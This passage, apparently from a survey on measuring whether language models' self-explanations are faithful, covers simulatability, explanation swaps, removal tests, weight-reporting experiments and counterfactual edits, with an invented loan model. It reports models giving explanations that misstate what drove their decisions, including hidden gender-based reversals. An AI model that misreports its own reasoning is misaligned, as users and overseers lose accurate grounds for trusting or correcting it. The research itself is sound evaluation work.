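In the best-known example, a self-driving car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside it (two doctors, an executive and one other), or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that swerving would create a new danger for people outside the car, and that keeping to the current path is generally preferable. The researchers then swapped the genders. The explanation implies that the car should still continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle, against actively harming people, and made a choice that contradicted it when the genders were swapped.

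Neither explanation mentioned gender, which was the only difference between the two scenarios. Each model answered each version only once, so either reversal could be random, and GPT-5.2's remark about choosing arbitrarily suggests that it sometimes treats such cases as ties. But it is less likely that both models would make the same reversal by chance. Asking each model both versions 30 times would show whether the reversals were random.

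### Swapping in another model's explanation

NSG could be positive even if a model's explanations contain no special information about its own decisions, because any sensible discussion of a patient's symptoms might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and measured NSG again.

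One of their examples concerns a saleswoman in her thirties with a bachelor's degree, an entry-level job, low pay and less than two years at the company. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Sonnet 4.5 emphasized low pay and a junior position for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed each model's new answer when they read that model's explanation, and guessed wrong when they read the other model's.

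The average effect was much smaller. These are the results for the three largest or strongest models in each family:

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
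| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Models' own explanations had a consistent advantage over borrowed ones, and the confidence intervals exclude zero in every family. Predictors without explanations were wrong about 30 percent of the time, so an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG amounts to roughly one more correct prediction in 100. Borrowed explanations did about nine-tenths as well as the models' own, so most of the headline NSG reflects information that another capable model could have supplied without taking part in the decision.

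Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that an outsider can't obtain from its inputs and outputs. Some of the advantage might come from the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which they can use when they explain themselves. Such reasoning can't account for all of it, because the Gemma 3 models don't write any and still had an advantage. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exchanged explanations, GPT-5.2's advantage was largest, at 8.9 points, with its reasoning turned off.

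This still doesn't show that the models examined their own decisions. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that models may instead have learned facts about themselves during training. A model might not even need such facts. If GPT-5.2 has learned to associate a short time at a company with leaving, that association could lead it to predict that the saleswoman will leave and, separately, to mention her time at the company when asked for reasons. The explanation would then help predict GPT-5.2 better than Sonnet 4.5, even though GPT-5.2 used no information about how it reached its answer.

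The choice of predictors may also have affected the result. Mayne and colleagues write in the main text that they excluded predictors related to either model in a swap, but the formula in their appendix excludes only those related to the model that wrote the explanation. If they followed the formula, they tested the original and borrowed explanations with slightly different groups of predictors. Some predictors are much more accurate than others, so this could affect a difference of only about one prediction in 100.

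A small advantage doesn't show that models have little self-knowledge, either. Two models that rely on common medical knowledge will have similar reasons for the same diagnosis, so self-knowledge can add little. The invented loan model, by contrast, has an unusual rule about one postcode. Another model asked to justify the refusal would almost certainly cite the income, so if the loan model named the postcode, its own explanation would have a very large advantage. A swap test is therefore most informative about models whose reasons another model would not give.

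### Choosing the counterfactual inputs

Gain and NSG, like precision, depend on which counterfactual inputs are used. Chen and colleagues use generated questions, which suit almost any subject but can end up testing whether the predictor knows the same facts as the model. Other researchers edit the original input. Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time. It produced an executive on an entry-level salary and a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40, and a model's answers about such people are weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

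Using neighboring rows from a dataset avoids impossible cases and lets several features change together, but it also makes failures harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, citing mainly her managerial job. It reversed its prediction for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both changed at once, the test can't show which one mattered.

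Real data can also contain too few of the cases that would expose a hidden rule. Suppose almost everyone in the postcode that the invented loan model disfavors has a low income. A tester who uses only real applications would rarely find a high earner from that postcode, so the explanation "the income is too low" would predict most decisions correctly. Constructed applications would reveal the problem quickly, but they would not show how often the explanation misleads ordinary applicants. Real applications are better for measuring that.

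For Qwen3-32B, NSG fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues let the two inputs differ in more features, from at most one to at most three and then five. They also tried questions about social stereotypes, using a language model to make the edits and check that they were possible. On 2,013 pairs, NSG was 9.4 percent for Qwen3-32B and 2.9 percent for gemma-3-27B-it, far below the roughly 35 percent that both models had on the main datasets. The drop could be due to the change of subject or to the different way of making counterfactuals.

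Hong and Roth, who kept to StrategyQA throughout, based four kinds of edit on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which say that speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. They compared these with questions written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. In their human study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without and then with its explanations:

| How the new question was made | Example | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
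|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing an assumption | "Would the top of Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan?" becomes the same question with the sea 4,000 meters higher | 36% | 40% |
| Substituting a related term | "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "a sports car?" | 76% | 80% |
| Changing a quantity or degree | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Adding context | "Is this animal a good pet?" now specifies a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
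| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |

Each row covers 100 predictions per condition, so the differences in gain amount to a few answers and don't establish which method is best. Starting accuracy varies much more. Reversing an assumption and substituting a term both produced a gain of 4 points, but because the volunteers started at 36 percent on the first and 76 percent on the second, NSG is about 6 percent for the first and 17 percent for the second. Two testers could study the same explanations and report very different scores because they asked different kinds of question.

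### Choosing the predictor

Stronger predictors benefit less from explanations because they guess better without them. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the three weaker predictors. NSG does not fully remove this difference. Calculated from the accuracies for each predictor, it is about 23 or 24 percent for the two stronger ones and 33 to 36 percent for the others, although the stronger ones judged a smaller set of pairs. The predictors agreed much better on which models had the most useful explanations, with agreement on the ranking of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). NSG is therefore more reliable for comparing models under the same predictors than as an absolute measure.

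How much an explanation helps also depends on how well the predictor can use it. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users had a higher NSG than the same models' chains of thought. The chains of thought averaged 722 words, more than five times as long as the explanations, and the predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that explanations changed model predictors' guesses only slightly in experiments that did not anonymize the task. The predictors could rely on what they already expected of such a task. In the invented loan case, a predictor that assumes all lenders care about income might expect an approval at 60,000 even after reading that the postcode decided the outcome, and the gain would be zero although the explanation was faithful.

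Testers try to prevent this with instructions. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which also measures NSG, tells the predictor to work out what the model's reasoning relied on and apply the same process to the new question. The predictor may not follow this instruction. A tester could check by supplying explanations known to be faithful, such as a description of a simple rule built into a model, and seeing whether predictions improve.

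Scoring rules can change the result even more. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised prediction accuracy by an average of about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 points for GPT-4.1, compared with only 2 points for the volunteers. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while the volunteers had to answer yes or no.

GPT-4's post-hoc explanations improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions on questions written by GPT-4. Without explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed on 59.0 percent of questions and was right on 81.8 percent of those, so it got 48.3 percent of all questions right. With explanations, it guessed on 90.6 percent and was right on 88.4 percent of those, or 80.1 percent of all questions. If it had guessed more often but no more accurately, its overall accuracy would still have risen to about 74 percent. Most of the gain of nearly 32 points therefore came from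 guessing more often. If it had flipped a coin whenever it didn't guess, both with and without explanations, the gain would have been about 16 points.

The models agreed with the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60 percent of the time, so they were not close substitutes for people on these questions. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, or an NSG of about 5 percent. Even this may overstate how much the explanations helped, because the volunteers always saw them in the second phase, after thinking about the questions once.

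The volunteers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their written comments show how an explanation could make someone more confident and less accurate. One volunteer had made a correct prediction of GPT-4's answer, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, and switched to a wrong prediction.

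## Checking the factors a model says mattered

Prediction tests depend on a predictor, who may misread the explanation or guess the right answer without it. If an explanation names particular words in the input, a tester can check it without a predictor. The tester asks the model which words mattered, masks them, and submits the masked text in a new conversation. If the original answer depended on those words, the model should now answer differently or reply that it can't decide.

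Testers usually replace the words with a marker such as "[REDACTED]", because deleting them can make the text ungrammatical, and that alone might change the answer. They start a new conversation because the old one still contains the original words. The explanation from the loan model in the invented example fails this test, because the model still refuses the loan when the income is masked.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

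Masking can make an answer less likely without changing it. If testers can obtain the probability of an answer, they can use two scores in place of a pass or a fail. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the original answer falls when the named words are missing. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when everything else is missing:

comprehensiveness = P(answer, full text) − P(answer, text without the named words)

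sufficiency = P(answer, full text) − P(answer, named words only)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, since the named words should produce nearly the same answer on their own. Suppose the invented loan model refuses the full application with probability 0.90. It would get very different scores for naming the postcode, which decided the outcome, and for naming the income:

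| Factor the invented model names | Refusal probability, full text | Without the factor | With only the factor | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Income | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The two scores can disagree when an answer has more than one cause. Suppose a second invented model refuses anyone from the disfavored postcode and also anyone who earns under 35,000. The applicant meets both conditions, so masking either one alone changes nothing. Each factor therefore has a comprehensiveness near 0, which makes it look irrelevant, but its sufficiency is also near 0, which shows that it is enough for a refusal. The explanation "The income is too low" would be correct but incomplete, because the applicant would still be refused with a higher income.

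Neither score penalizes a long list. If the model names every word in the application, the "named words only" version is the full application, so sufficiency is exactly 0. The version without the named words is blank, so comprehensiveness is probably high. A tester should therefore compare only explanations of similar length.

Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, but a tester can estimate them by submitting each version many times and counting the refusals. Madsen and colleagues describe earlier researchers who tried a shortcut, asking ChatGPT to give its confidence and the importance of each word as numbers. The numbers were poorly calibrated, and ChatGPT tended not to classify a text when information was missing. Madsen and colleagues used that tendency in their own test, which needs only the model's written answers.

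### Word lists, redactions and edits

They tested three kinds of explanation. For film reviews, the instructions were roughly as follows:

- **Word list:** List the most important words, such that nobody could determine the sentiment without them. The researchers' software then masks these words.
- **Redaction:** Return the review with those words already masked.
- **Edit:** Change the review so that its sentiment is the opposite, with as few changes as possible.

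In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model to classify the review as "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown", and warned it that some words might be missing. They used the same prompt before and after the change. A word list or redaction passed if the model could no longer classify the review, and an edit passed if the model gave the opposite classification.

In the worked examples, the classification, the explanation and the check each took place in a separate conversation, so the model did not see its classification when it wrote the explanation. This prevents the model from merely justifying its earlier answer, but it differs from a user asking "why?" in the same conversation after a refusal.

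Madsen and colleagues tested Llama2 (70 billion and 7 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion and 7 billion) and Mistral 7B. They used 25,000 film reviews from IMDB and three smaller datasets. bAbI-1 contains questions about where people are in simple artificial stories, MCTest contains multiple-choice questions about stories, and the task in RTE is to decide whether one text follows from another.

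They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one might be asked to make it negative, return it unchanged, and pass. The results varied by model, task and kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Llama2 and Mistral, on film reviews | Llama2 and Mistral on the other tasks; Falcon throughout |
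| Word list | Llama2 70B on bAbI-1 and RTE; Mistral 7B on film reviews | Llama2 70B on film reviews and MCTest; Llama2 7B and Falcon 7B in general |
| Redaction | Falcon 40B on film reviews and MCTest; Llama2 70B on the same tasks as its word lists | Falcon 40B on bAbI-1, where the smaller Falcon did better |

No model was reliable across all three kinds of explanation, even on film reviews alone. Llama2 70B, for example, could edit reviews successfully, but its lists of important words were not trustworthy. All five models date from 2023, so the table is mainly of historical interest. Newer and larger models may do better, at least on edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often proposed edits that changed their own answers.

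In one example, Llama2 70B gave inconsistent explanations for classifying a review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly as negative. The review called the film "awful" and the worst the reviewer had seen in a long time, and complained that an Australian story seemed to be set in America. When asked for the most important words, the model listed "awful" and "worst". It still classified the review as negative with those two words masked, so the list failed the check. When asked to redact the review itself, the model masked "Kelly", "America" and "Irish" but left "awful" and "worst" in place, and this explanation also failed.

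The edit passed, but Llama2 had not followed the instruction to make as few changes as possible. It had replaced the whole review with a new one that called the film a must-see, and a rewrite that large doesn't show which words made the original negative. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) later found the same weakness in other models' edits.

Madsen and colleagues also tested different prompt wordings on Llama2 70B. They swapped "[REDACTED]" for "[REMOVED]", and they either named the target sentiment or asked for the opposite of the current one. They also asked for the sentiment in three ways: what it is, what "you" would classify it as, and what "a human" would classify it as. These changes mostly made little difference. The main exception was the multiple-choice tasks, where "the opposite" of an answer is ambiguous.

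The researchers had expected the choice between "you" and "a human" to matter if the model could simulate its own decisions, because it might then give better explanations when asked about itself. Llama2 70B's explanations were no better when it was asked about itself, which suggests it answered both questions in the same way, perhaps from general knowledge of how reviews express opinions. But this is weak evidence, because a model that classifies reviews much as people do could correctly give the same explanation for both.

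### Why a failed check says less than a passed one

If a model names two words as important but gives the same answer without them, those words were not necessary in that case. The model may still be able to explain itself, since a different prompt, or a second response to the same prompt, might have produced a better list. Madsen and colleagues collected only one response to each prompt, so they describe negative results as less informative than positive ones. They still consider a single unfaithful prompt variant a serious problem, because ordinary users ask once and rarely check.

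A failed check also doesn't mean the named words had no effect. In the Ned Kelly review, "awful" and "worst" very likely contributed to the classification, but the complaint about the setting was enough to keep it negative. Llama2 failed the check because the prompt had asked for all the words it needed to classify the review. A user who had only asked which words mattered would not have been badly misled.

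Some models still classify a text after all of it has been masked. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, gave three models the titles of food recalls and asked them to name the kind of hazard. When the entire title was masked, Google's Gemma 2B always answered "biological", and Gemma 7B answered "foreign bodies" 92 percent of the time. In 83 percent of cases, Meta's Llama 3 8B responded that the text was missing, but it did so in only 19 percent when the task was to classify film reviews.

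A model's default answer can distort a removal test in either direction. Gemma 2B answers "biological" when enough words are masked, so if a pass requires the answer "unknown", it will fail however good its list is. If a pass requires only a different answer, it can never pass on the roughly 30 percent of titles it originally classified as biological, and it will always pass on the others once enough words are masked. A tester should first submit a blank text to see which answer the model gives when it has no information.

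Masking may also affect the model in ways unrelated to the missing information. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that merely adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower performance, so a text full of markers could plausibly do so too. However, Madsen and colleagues found that telling Llama2 70B about possible redactions hardly changed its accuracy on complete texts. They also found that the model's own redactions gave nearly the same results as redactions their software made from the model's word lists.

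A pass is more informative, but only if the model has not masked too much. A model that redacts everything leaves nothing to classify, so it passes without identifying what mattered. Madsen and colleagues set no limit on the number of words a model could mask. They report that they didn't see models redact everything, but milder over-masking could still inflate the results. In the invented loan case, a model that masks the income, postcode, job and age would probably pass, and the applicant would not learn that only the postcode mattered.

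Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka closed this loophole in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* by asking for exactly one word and discarding responses that named more. They tested two versions of Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, on three classification tasks. An explanation passed if masking the word changed the model's answer. Explanations given as word lists passed in 12 to 25 percent of cases, and those given as redactions passed in 10 to 32 percent.

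Often no single word could have changed the answer, which partly explains why these rates look so low. The researchers masked each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the answer fell, which is the comprehensiveness of a one-word explanation. On 1,000 short posts from the dataset Sentiment140, masking the word with the largest effect changed the smaller model's answer 34.2 percent of the time, while masking the word the model had named changed it 12.4 percent of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 30.4 and 13.4 percent.

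Since the classification has two main outcomes, the word with the largest effect gives roughly the highest pass rate that any single word could achieve. The words the models chose reached 36 percent of that maximum in one case and 44 percent in the other. Knowing the maximum makes a removal test easier to interpret, just as knowing the limit set by a model's randomness helps with interpreting NSG.

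### Words that a person would also pick

An explanation could score high on a removal test by naming words that are obviously relevant to the task, even if it doesn't reflect how the model made its decision. Almost anyone could guess that "salmonella" matters in the title of a food recall. Randl and colleagues therefore compared the words each model named with words marked as important by people who knew nothing about how the models worked.

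The researchers used 200 recall titles and 200 excerpts from film reviews, and asked the models for as many phrases as the human annotators had marked. They then masked the text in steps of 20 percent, starting with the most important words, and recorded when the answer changed. If the explanation is faithful, the answer should change early. They also masked the text starting with the least important words, in which case the answer should change late. These two orders correspond roughly to comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

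On the recall titles, the words the models named and the words people had marked were both among the most faithful explanations in the comparison. On the film reviews, the human-marked words were again among the most faithful for the two larger models. The researchers conclude that the models' explanations are faithful because they imitate human judgments. Madsen and colleagues had raised the same possibility in general terms. If a model reproduces human behavior well enough both when it classifies and when it explains, its explanations will pass the test even if it has no knowledge of its own decision process.

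Such explanations are still useful when the model decides as a person would, but misleading when it doesn't. As with exchanging explanations between models, the informative cases are those where a sensible outsider would name the wrong factor. A tester could look for them by comparing the model's list of factors with a human list and examining the inputs where the lists differ.

In the same study, the models' success with edits varied greatly. This is the share of edits that changed the model's answer:

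| Model | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 94% |

In the failures on food recalls, the models picked out the words that probably mattered but didn't change them in a useful way. The Gemma models tended to put "salmonella" in bold, and Llama 3 replaced it with "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard. Randl and colleagues suggest that naming the target category in the prompt would help.

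Their follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), covered models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and added a third task. It again found that the extracted words largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully reflect how the models decided. The researchers call these words the model's "guess" at an explanation. As a remedy for failed edits, they had the model generate several varied edits, submitted each one, and kept those that changed its answer.

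Repeated attempts can work even when most edits fail. Llama 3's edits succeeded 29 percent of the time on the food recalls. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, seven attempts would produce at least one valid edit about 91 percent of the time. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a model that swaps one bacterium for another may do so repeatedly. The method was also 16 times faster on average than SHAP, which estimates the importance of words by running the model on many altered inputs.

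An edit that passes this selection is good evidence about the model's behavior, because the tester has checked it, but it does not show that the model understands its own decisions. A program that changed words at random would eventually find edits that pass the same check.

### Testing reports against known weights

Removal tests can't show exactly how much each factor counted. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by training models to give each factor a weight the researchers had chosen.

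The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. To choose, the decision-maker multiplied each attribute's value by its weight, added the results, and took the option with the higher total.

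Applied to the invented loan case, the bank might train a model to choose between two applicants with a weight of 20 for income and −80 for living in the disfavored postcode, with both attributes on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Invented applicant | Income | Disfavored postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1 | (20 × 0.9) − (80 × 1) = −62 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | (20 × 0.3) − (80 × 0) = 6 |

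The model should choose the second applicant despite the lower income. If it then reports a weight of 80 for income and 0 for the postcode, the bank knows the report is wrong and by how much.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in total. The training examples never included the weights. The researchers then had the models make another 50 choices for each decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates closely matched the chosen weights.

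Next, they showed the models new pairs of options and asked how heavily the models were weighting each attribute, without asking for a choice. They repeated this ten times for each decision-maker and averaged the replies. They asked each question in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices.

The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none. At 0.54, the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the estimated weights. Both correlations are much higher than the untrained models', which were near zero, but a report about any particular attribute could still be far off. A bank could use such reports to decide which factors to investigate, but not to rule a factor out.

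The researchers then trained the models further on correct reports for 50 decision-makers and tested them on the other 50. They repeated this with the two groups swapped and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. People doing similar tasks reached about 0.80 at best in earlier work that Plunkett and colleagues cite.

The researchers trained the models to report the original random weights, even though the models had learned slightly different ones. The differences probably came from common sense, such as a general preference for larger condos. If the models had been trained to report the weights they actually learned, some of the improvement could have come from learning to report common preferences.

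### From trained preferences to ordinary decisions

Users mostly want explanations of decisions that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Plunkett and colleagues tested such decisions with 100 decision-makers who had not appeared in the training, so the models had to use what they had already learned to choose, for example, a cereal for Jean Valjean. Before the models were trained to report their weights, the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini. Afterward, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70, so the training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not created.

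These results are harder to interpret than those for random weights. A model that chooses cereals according to common tastes can describe its weights fairly well by describing common tastes. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale, for instance to give a negative number to an attribute they prefer to be low. That would make reports more accurate without giving the models any new information about their decisions.

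Even for the random weights, it is unclear how the models arrived at their reports. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting, and they acknowledge that training on the choices may also have created a tendency to report the matching weights. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the experiment can't show whether a model retrieved a stored fact about its preferences or monitored the process producing a decision.

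Suppose the invented loan model has learned that it usually gives income a high weight. It could report this accurately and still give an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal in which the postcode was decisive. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the experiment measures stable traits, not the computation behind a single answer. A removal test does concern a single answer, so a model could do well in the experiment and badly on a removal test.

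The choices in the experiment were also simpler than many real ones. Every option had the same five numerical attributes, and a fixed formula combined them. A loan application may contain free text, and a model might follow a rule that fixed weights describe poorly, such as ignoring income only for people from one postcode. The researchers chose weights because weights are easy to measure from behavior, and did not test whether the training helps with other kinds of decision process.

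Later work has kept the design. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) defines faithfulness as the correlation between the weights a model reports and the weights inferred from its choices, whether or not it has learned the intended ones. This definition is sensible because a model that learned the wrong weights can still report them accurately.

This kind of check assumes that the model gives factors reasonably stable weights that it can report. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) casts doubt on this for decisions that were not trained into the model. It found that models' choices were regular enough to predict new ones and to infer which attribute had driven a decision, but the models' own reports identified that attribute only some of the time. Exact agreement was also uncommon when the researchers reworded or repeated the prompt. They describe the pattern as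 probabilistic and specific to the decision at hand, rather than as a fixed preference.

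## Checking the edits a model says would change its answer

A proposed edit implies a definite answer to one particular input, whereas a list of important words doesn't show what would happen if those words were different. To check an edit, the tester asks the model to revise the input so that its answer would change, then submits the revised version in a new conversation, as Madsen and colleagues did with the résumé for a software job.

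An edit is valid if it changes the model's answer to the intended one, and minimal if no smaller edit would do so. If the edit is invalid, the model's prediction about its own behavior was wrong. If the edit is valid but far from minimal, the prediction was correct, but it is little help in finding where the model's answer changes.

### Measuring the size of an edit

Suppose another loan model decides on monthly income alone. It refuses an applicant who earns 2,000 and accepts anyone who earns 2,600 or more. The application form allows incomes from 1,000 to 6,000 in steps of 100.

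For data in tables, testers can use Gower's distance. For each feature, they divide the size of the change by the feature's full range, then average the results over all features:

distance = average of |new value − old value| / (highest value − lowest value)

The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every feature moves from one end of its range to the other. To find out how much of an edit was unnecessary, the tester subtracts the distance to the nearest input that would have changed the answer:

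excess distance = distance to the proposed edit − distance to the nearest valid edit

In the invented case there is only one feature, and its range is 5,000:

| Income in the proposed edit | Model's decision | Valid? | Distance | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Accept | Yes | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 2,600 | Accept | Yes | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2,100 | Refuse | No | 0.02 | Not counted |

An applicant who is told that an income of 5,000 would be enough may give up, even though a raise of 600 would be enough. An applicant who is told that the lowest sufficient income is 2,100 may get a raise of 100 to reach it, reapply, and be refused again.

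Mayne gives a medical example in a summary of *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. A model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, but would predict a low risk at 110 or below. An edit to 80 is valid but uninformative. If the model proposes an edit that is too small, a clinician might prescribe drugs to lower the pressure slightly, and the model would still predict a high risk.

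Edits to text are harder to measure. A common method counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and divides by the length of the longer text. Changing "I hate waking up early" to "I love waking up early" replaces 3 of 22 characters, or 14 percent. This measures how much changed, but not how much of the change was unnecessary, because nobody can search every possible text for the smallest edit that changes the model's answer. The method can also give the same score to edits that differ in important ways. All three loan edits would score the same, because changing "2,000" to "2,100", "2,600" or "5,000" replaces one character each time.

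### The trade-off between validity and minimality

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) avoided the problem with text by using small tables in which the researchers could check every possible input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues created three datasets:

- **Income:** Does a person of a given age and education earn over $50,000? (1,920 combinations)
- **House prices:** Does a house with a given area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost over $1.5 million? (1,600 combinations)
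- **Heart disease:** Does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have heart disease? (1,936 combinations)

The researchers asked each model about every combination, then used its answers to look up whether an edit was valid and which valid edit was nearest. The test compares a model's edits only with its own answers, so the model didn't have to be right about real incomes or house prices.

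The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One prompt simply asked for an edit that would change the model's answer. The other asked for the smallest such edit, explained Gower's distance, and told the model to land just on the other side of its decision boundary, which is the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

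| Dataset | Validity, any edit | Excess distance, any edit | Validity, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could make any edit, they nearly always changed their answer, but the edits were much larger than necessary. When they were asked for the smallest edit that would change their answer, most of their edits were too small to change it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best under this second prompt, with 67 percent of its edits on the income data changing its answer. The models found the smallest edit that worked in only about 3 percent of cases under the first prompt and 15 percent under the second, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any dataset.

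The excess distances in the last column cover only the edits that worked, so low values are not evidence of precision. A very small edit works only if the original input was already close to the boundary. In the invented loan case, there are 16 possible refused incomes, from 1,000 to 2,500. A rule that always adds 100 succeeds only for the applicant who earns 2,500, so its validity is 1/16, or about 6 percent, and its excess distance is 0. A rule that always proposes 6,000 has a validity of 100 percent and an excess distance of 0.68. Neither rule uses any information about the boundary at 2,600, yet together they produce the same pattern as the real models.

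More capable models had no clear advantage. Gemma 2 27B found a nearest valid edit on the income data more often than o3 (31.5 versus 26.2 percent), but o3 did better on the other two datasets. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures may not hold for current models.

### Why the models miss their own boundaries

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues varied the details of the test to see whether they caused the trade-off. None of the 20 wordings they tried for each prompt with Llama 3.3 70B produced edits that were both valid and minimal. The trade-off also remained when they replaced Gower's distance with three other measures or added randomness to the models' answers.

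The researchers also tested whether edits failed because the models had no stable boundary to find. They reworded the income question in 50 ways and asked Llama 3.3 70B about the whole dataset each time. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 percent of its invalid edits remained invalid under all 50 wordings, so most of its failures did not depend on the exact wording of the question.

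The researchers also tested whether the models failed because they were bad at calculating distances. They gave the models a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest. The three reasoning models, including o3, were right in 98 to 100 percent of 1,000 trials. The others were right in 58 to 72 percent, where guessing would get 25 percent. Poor arithmetic may have limited the weaker models, but it can't explain why o3 failed.

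The remaining factor was self-prediction, since a model has to know how it would answer inputs it hasn't seen to find the smallest valid edit. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answers. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive, and often wrote as if some other system would judge the result. This evidence is only suggestive, because a trace may leave out part of what the model computes.

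They then told the same model to propose at least five candidate edits, predict its own answer to each, and adjust the edit accordingly. The model followed the plan, but validity on the house data rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, for a 10,000-square-foot house, the model worked out that removing 500 square feet was the smallest available change, then predicted that this would bring the price below $1.5 million because area is an important factor. Many of its predictions in these traces were wrong.

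Mayne, Kearns and colleagues suggest that models are bad at this because ordinary training rewards them for predicting the outside world rather than their own behavior. They call for new training objectives. In his summary, Mayne is less certain about models trained by trial and error on long tasks, where knowing their own abilities might help them.

A tester who can submit inputs can find a model's decision boundary without relying on the model's own account of it. In the invented loan case, the edit to 5,000 shows that the boundary lies from 2,100 to 5,000. If higher incomes never hurt an application, the tester can submit an income near the middle of that range and keep halving the remaining range, which finds 2,600 in at most five further submissions. Text has no such scale to divide, but testers can have the model try again, as Randl and colleagues did. *iFlip* (2026) has a language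 model revise its edit repeatedly, using feedback such as the classifier's confidence and the words that most affected the classifier's output. It achieved a better balance of validity and minimality than three earlier methods.

### When the original answer stays in the conversation

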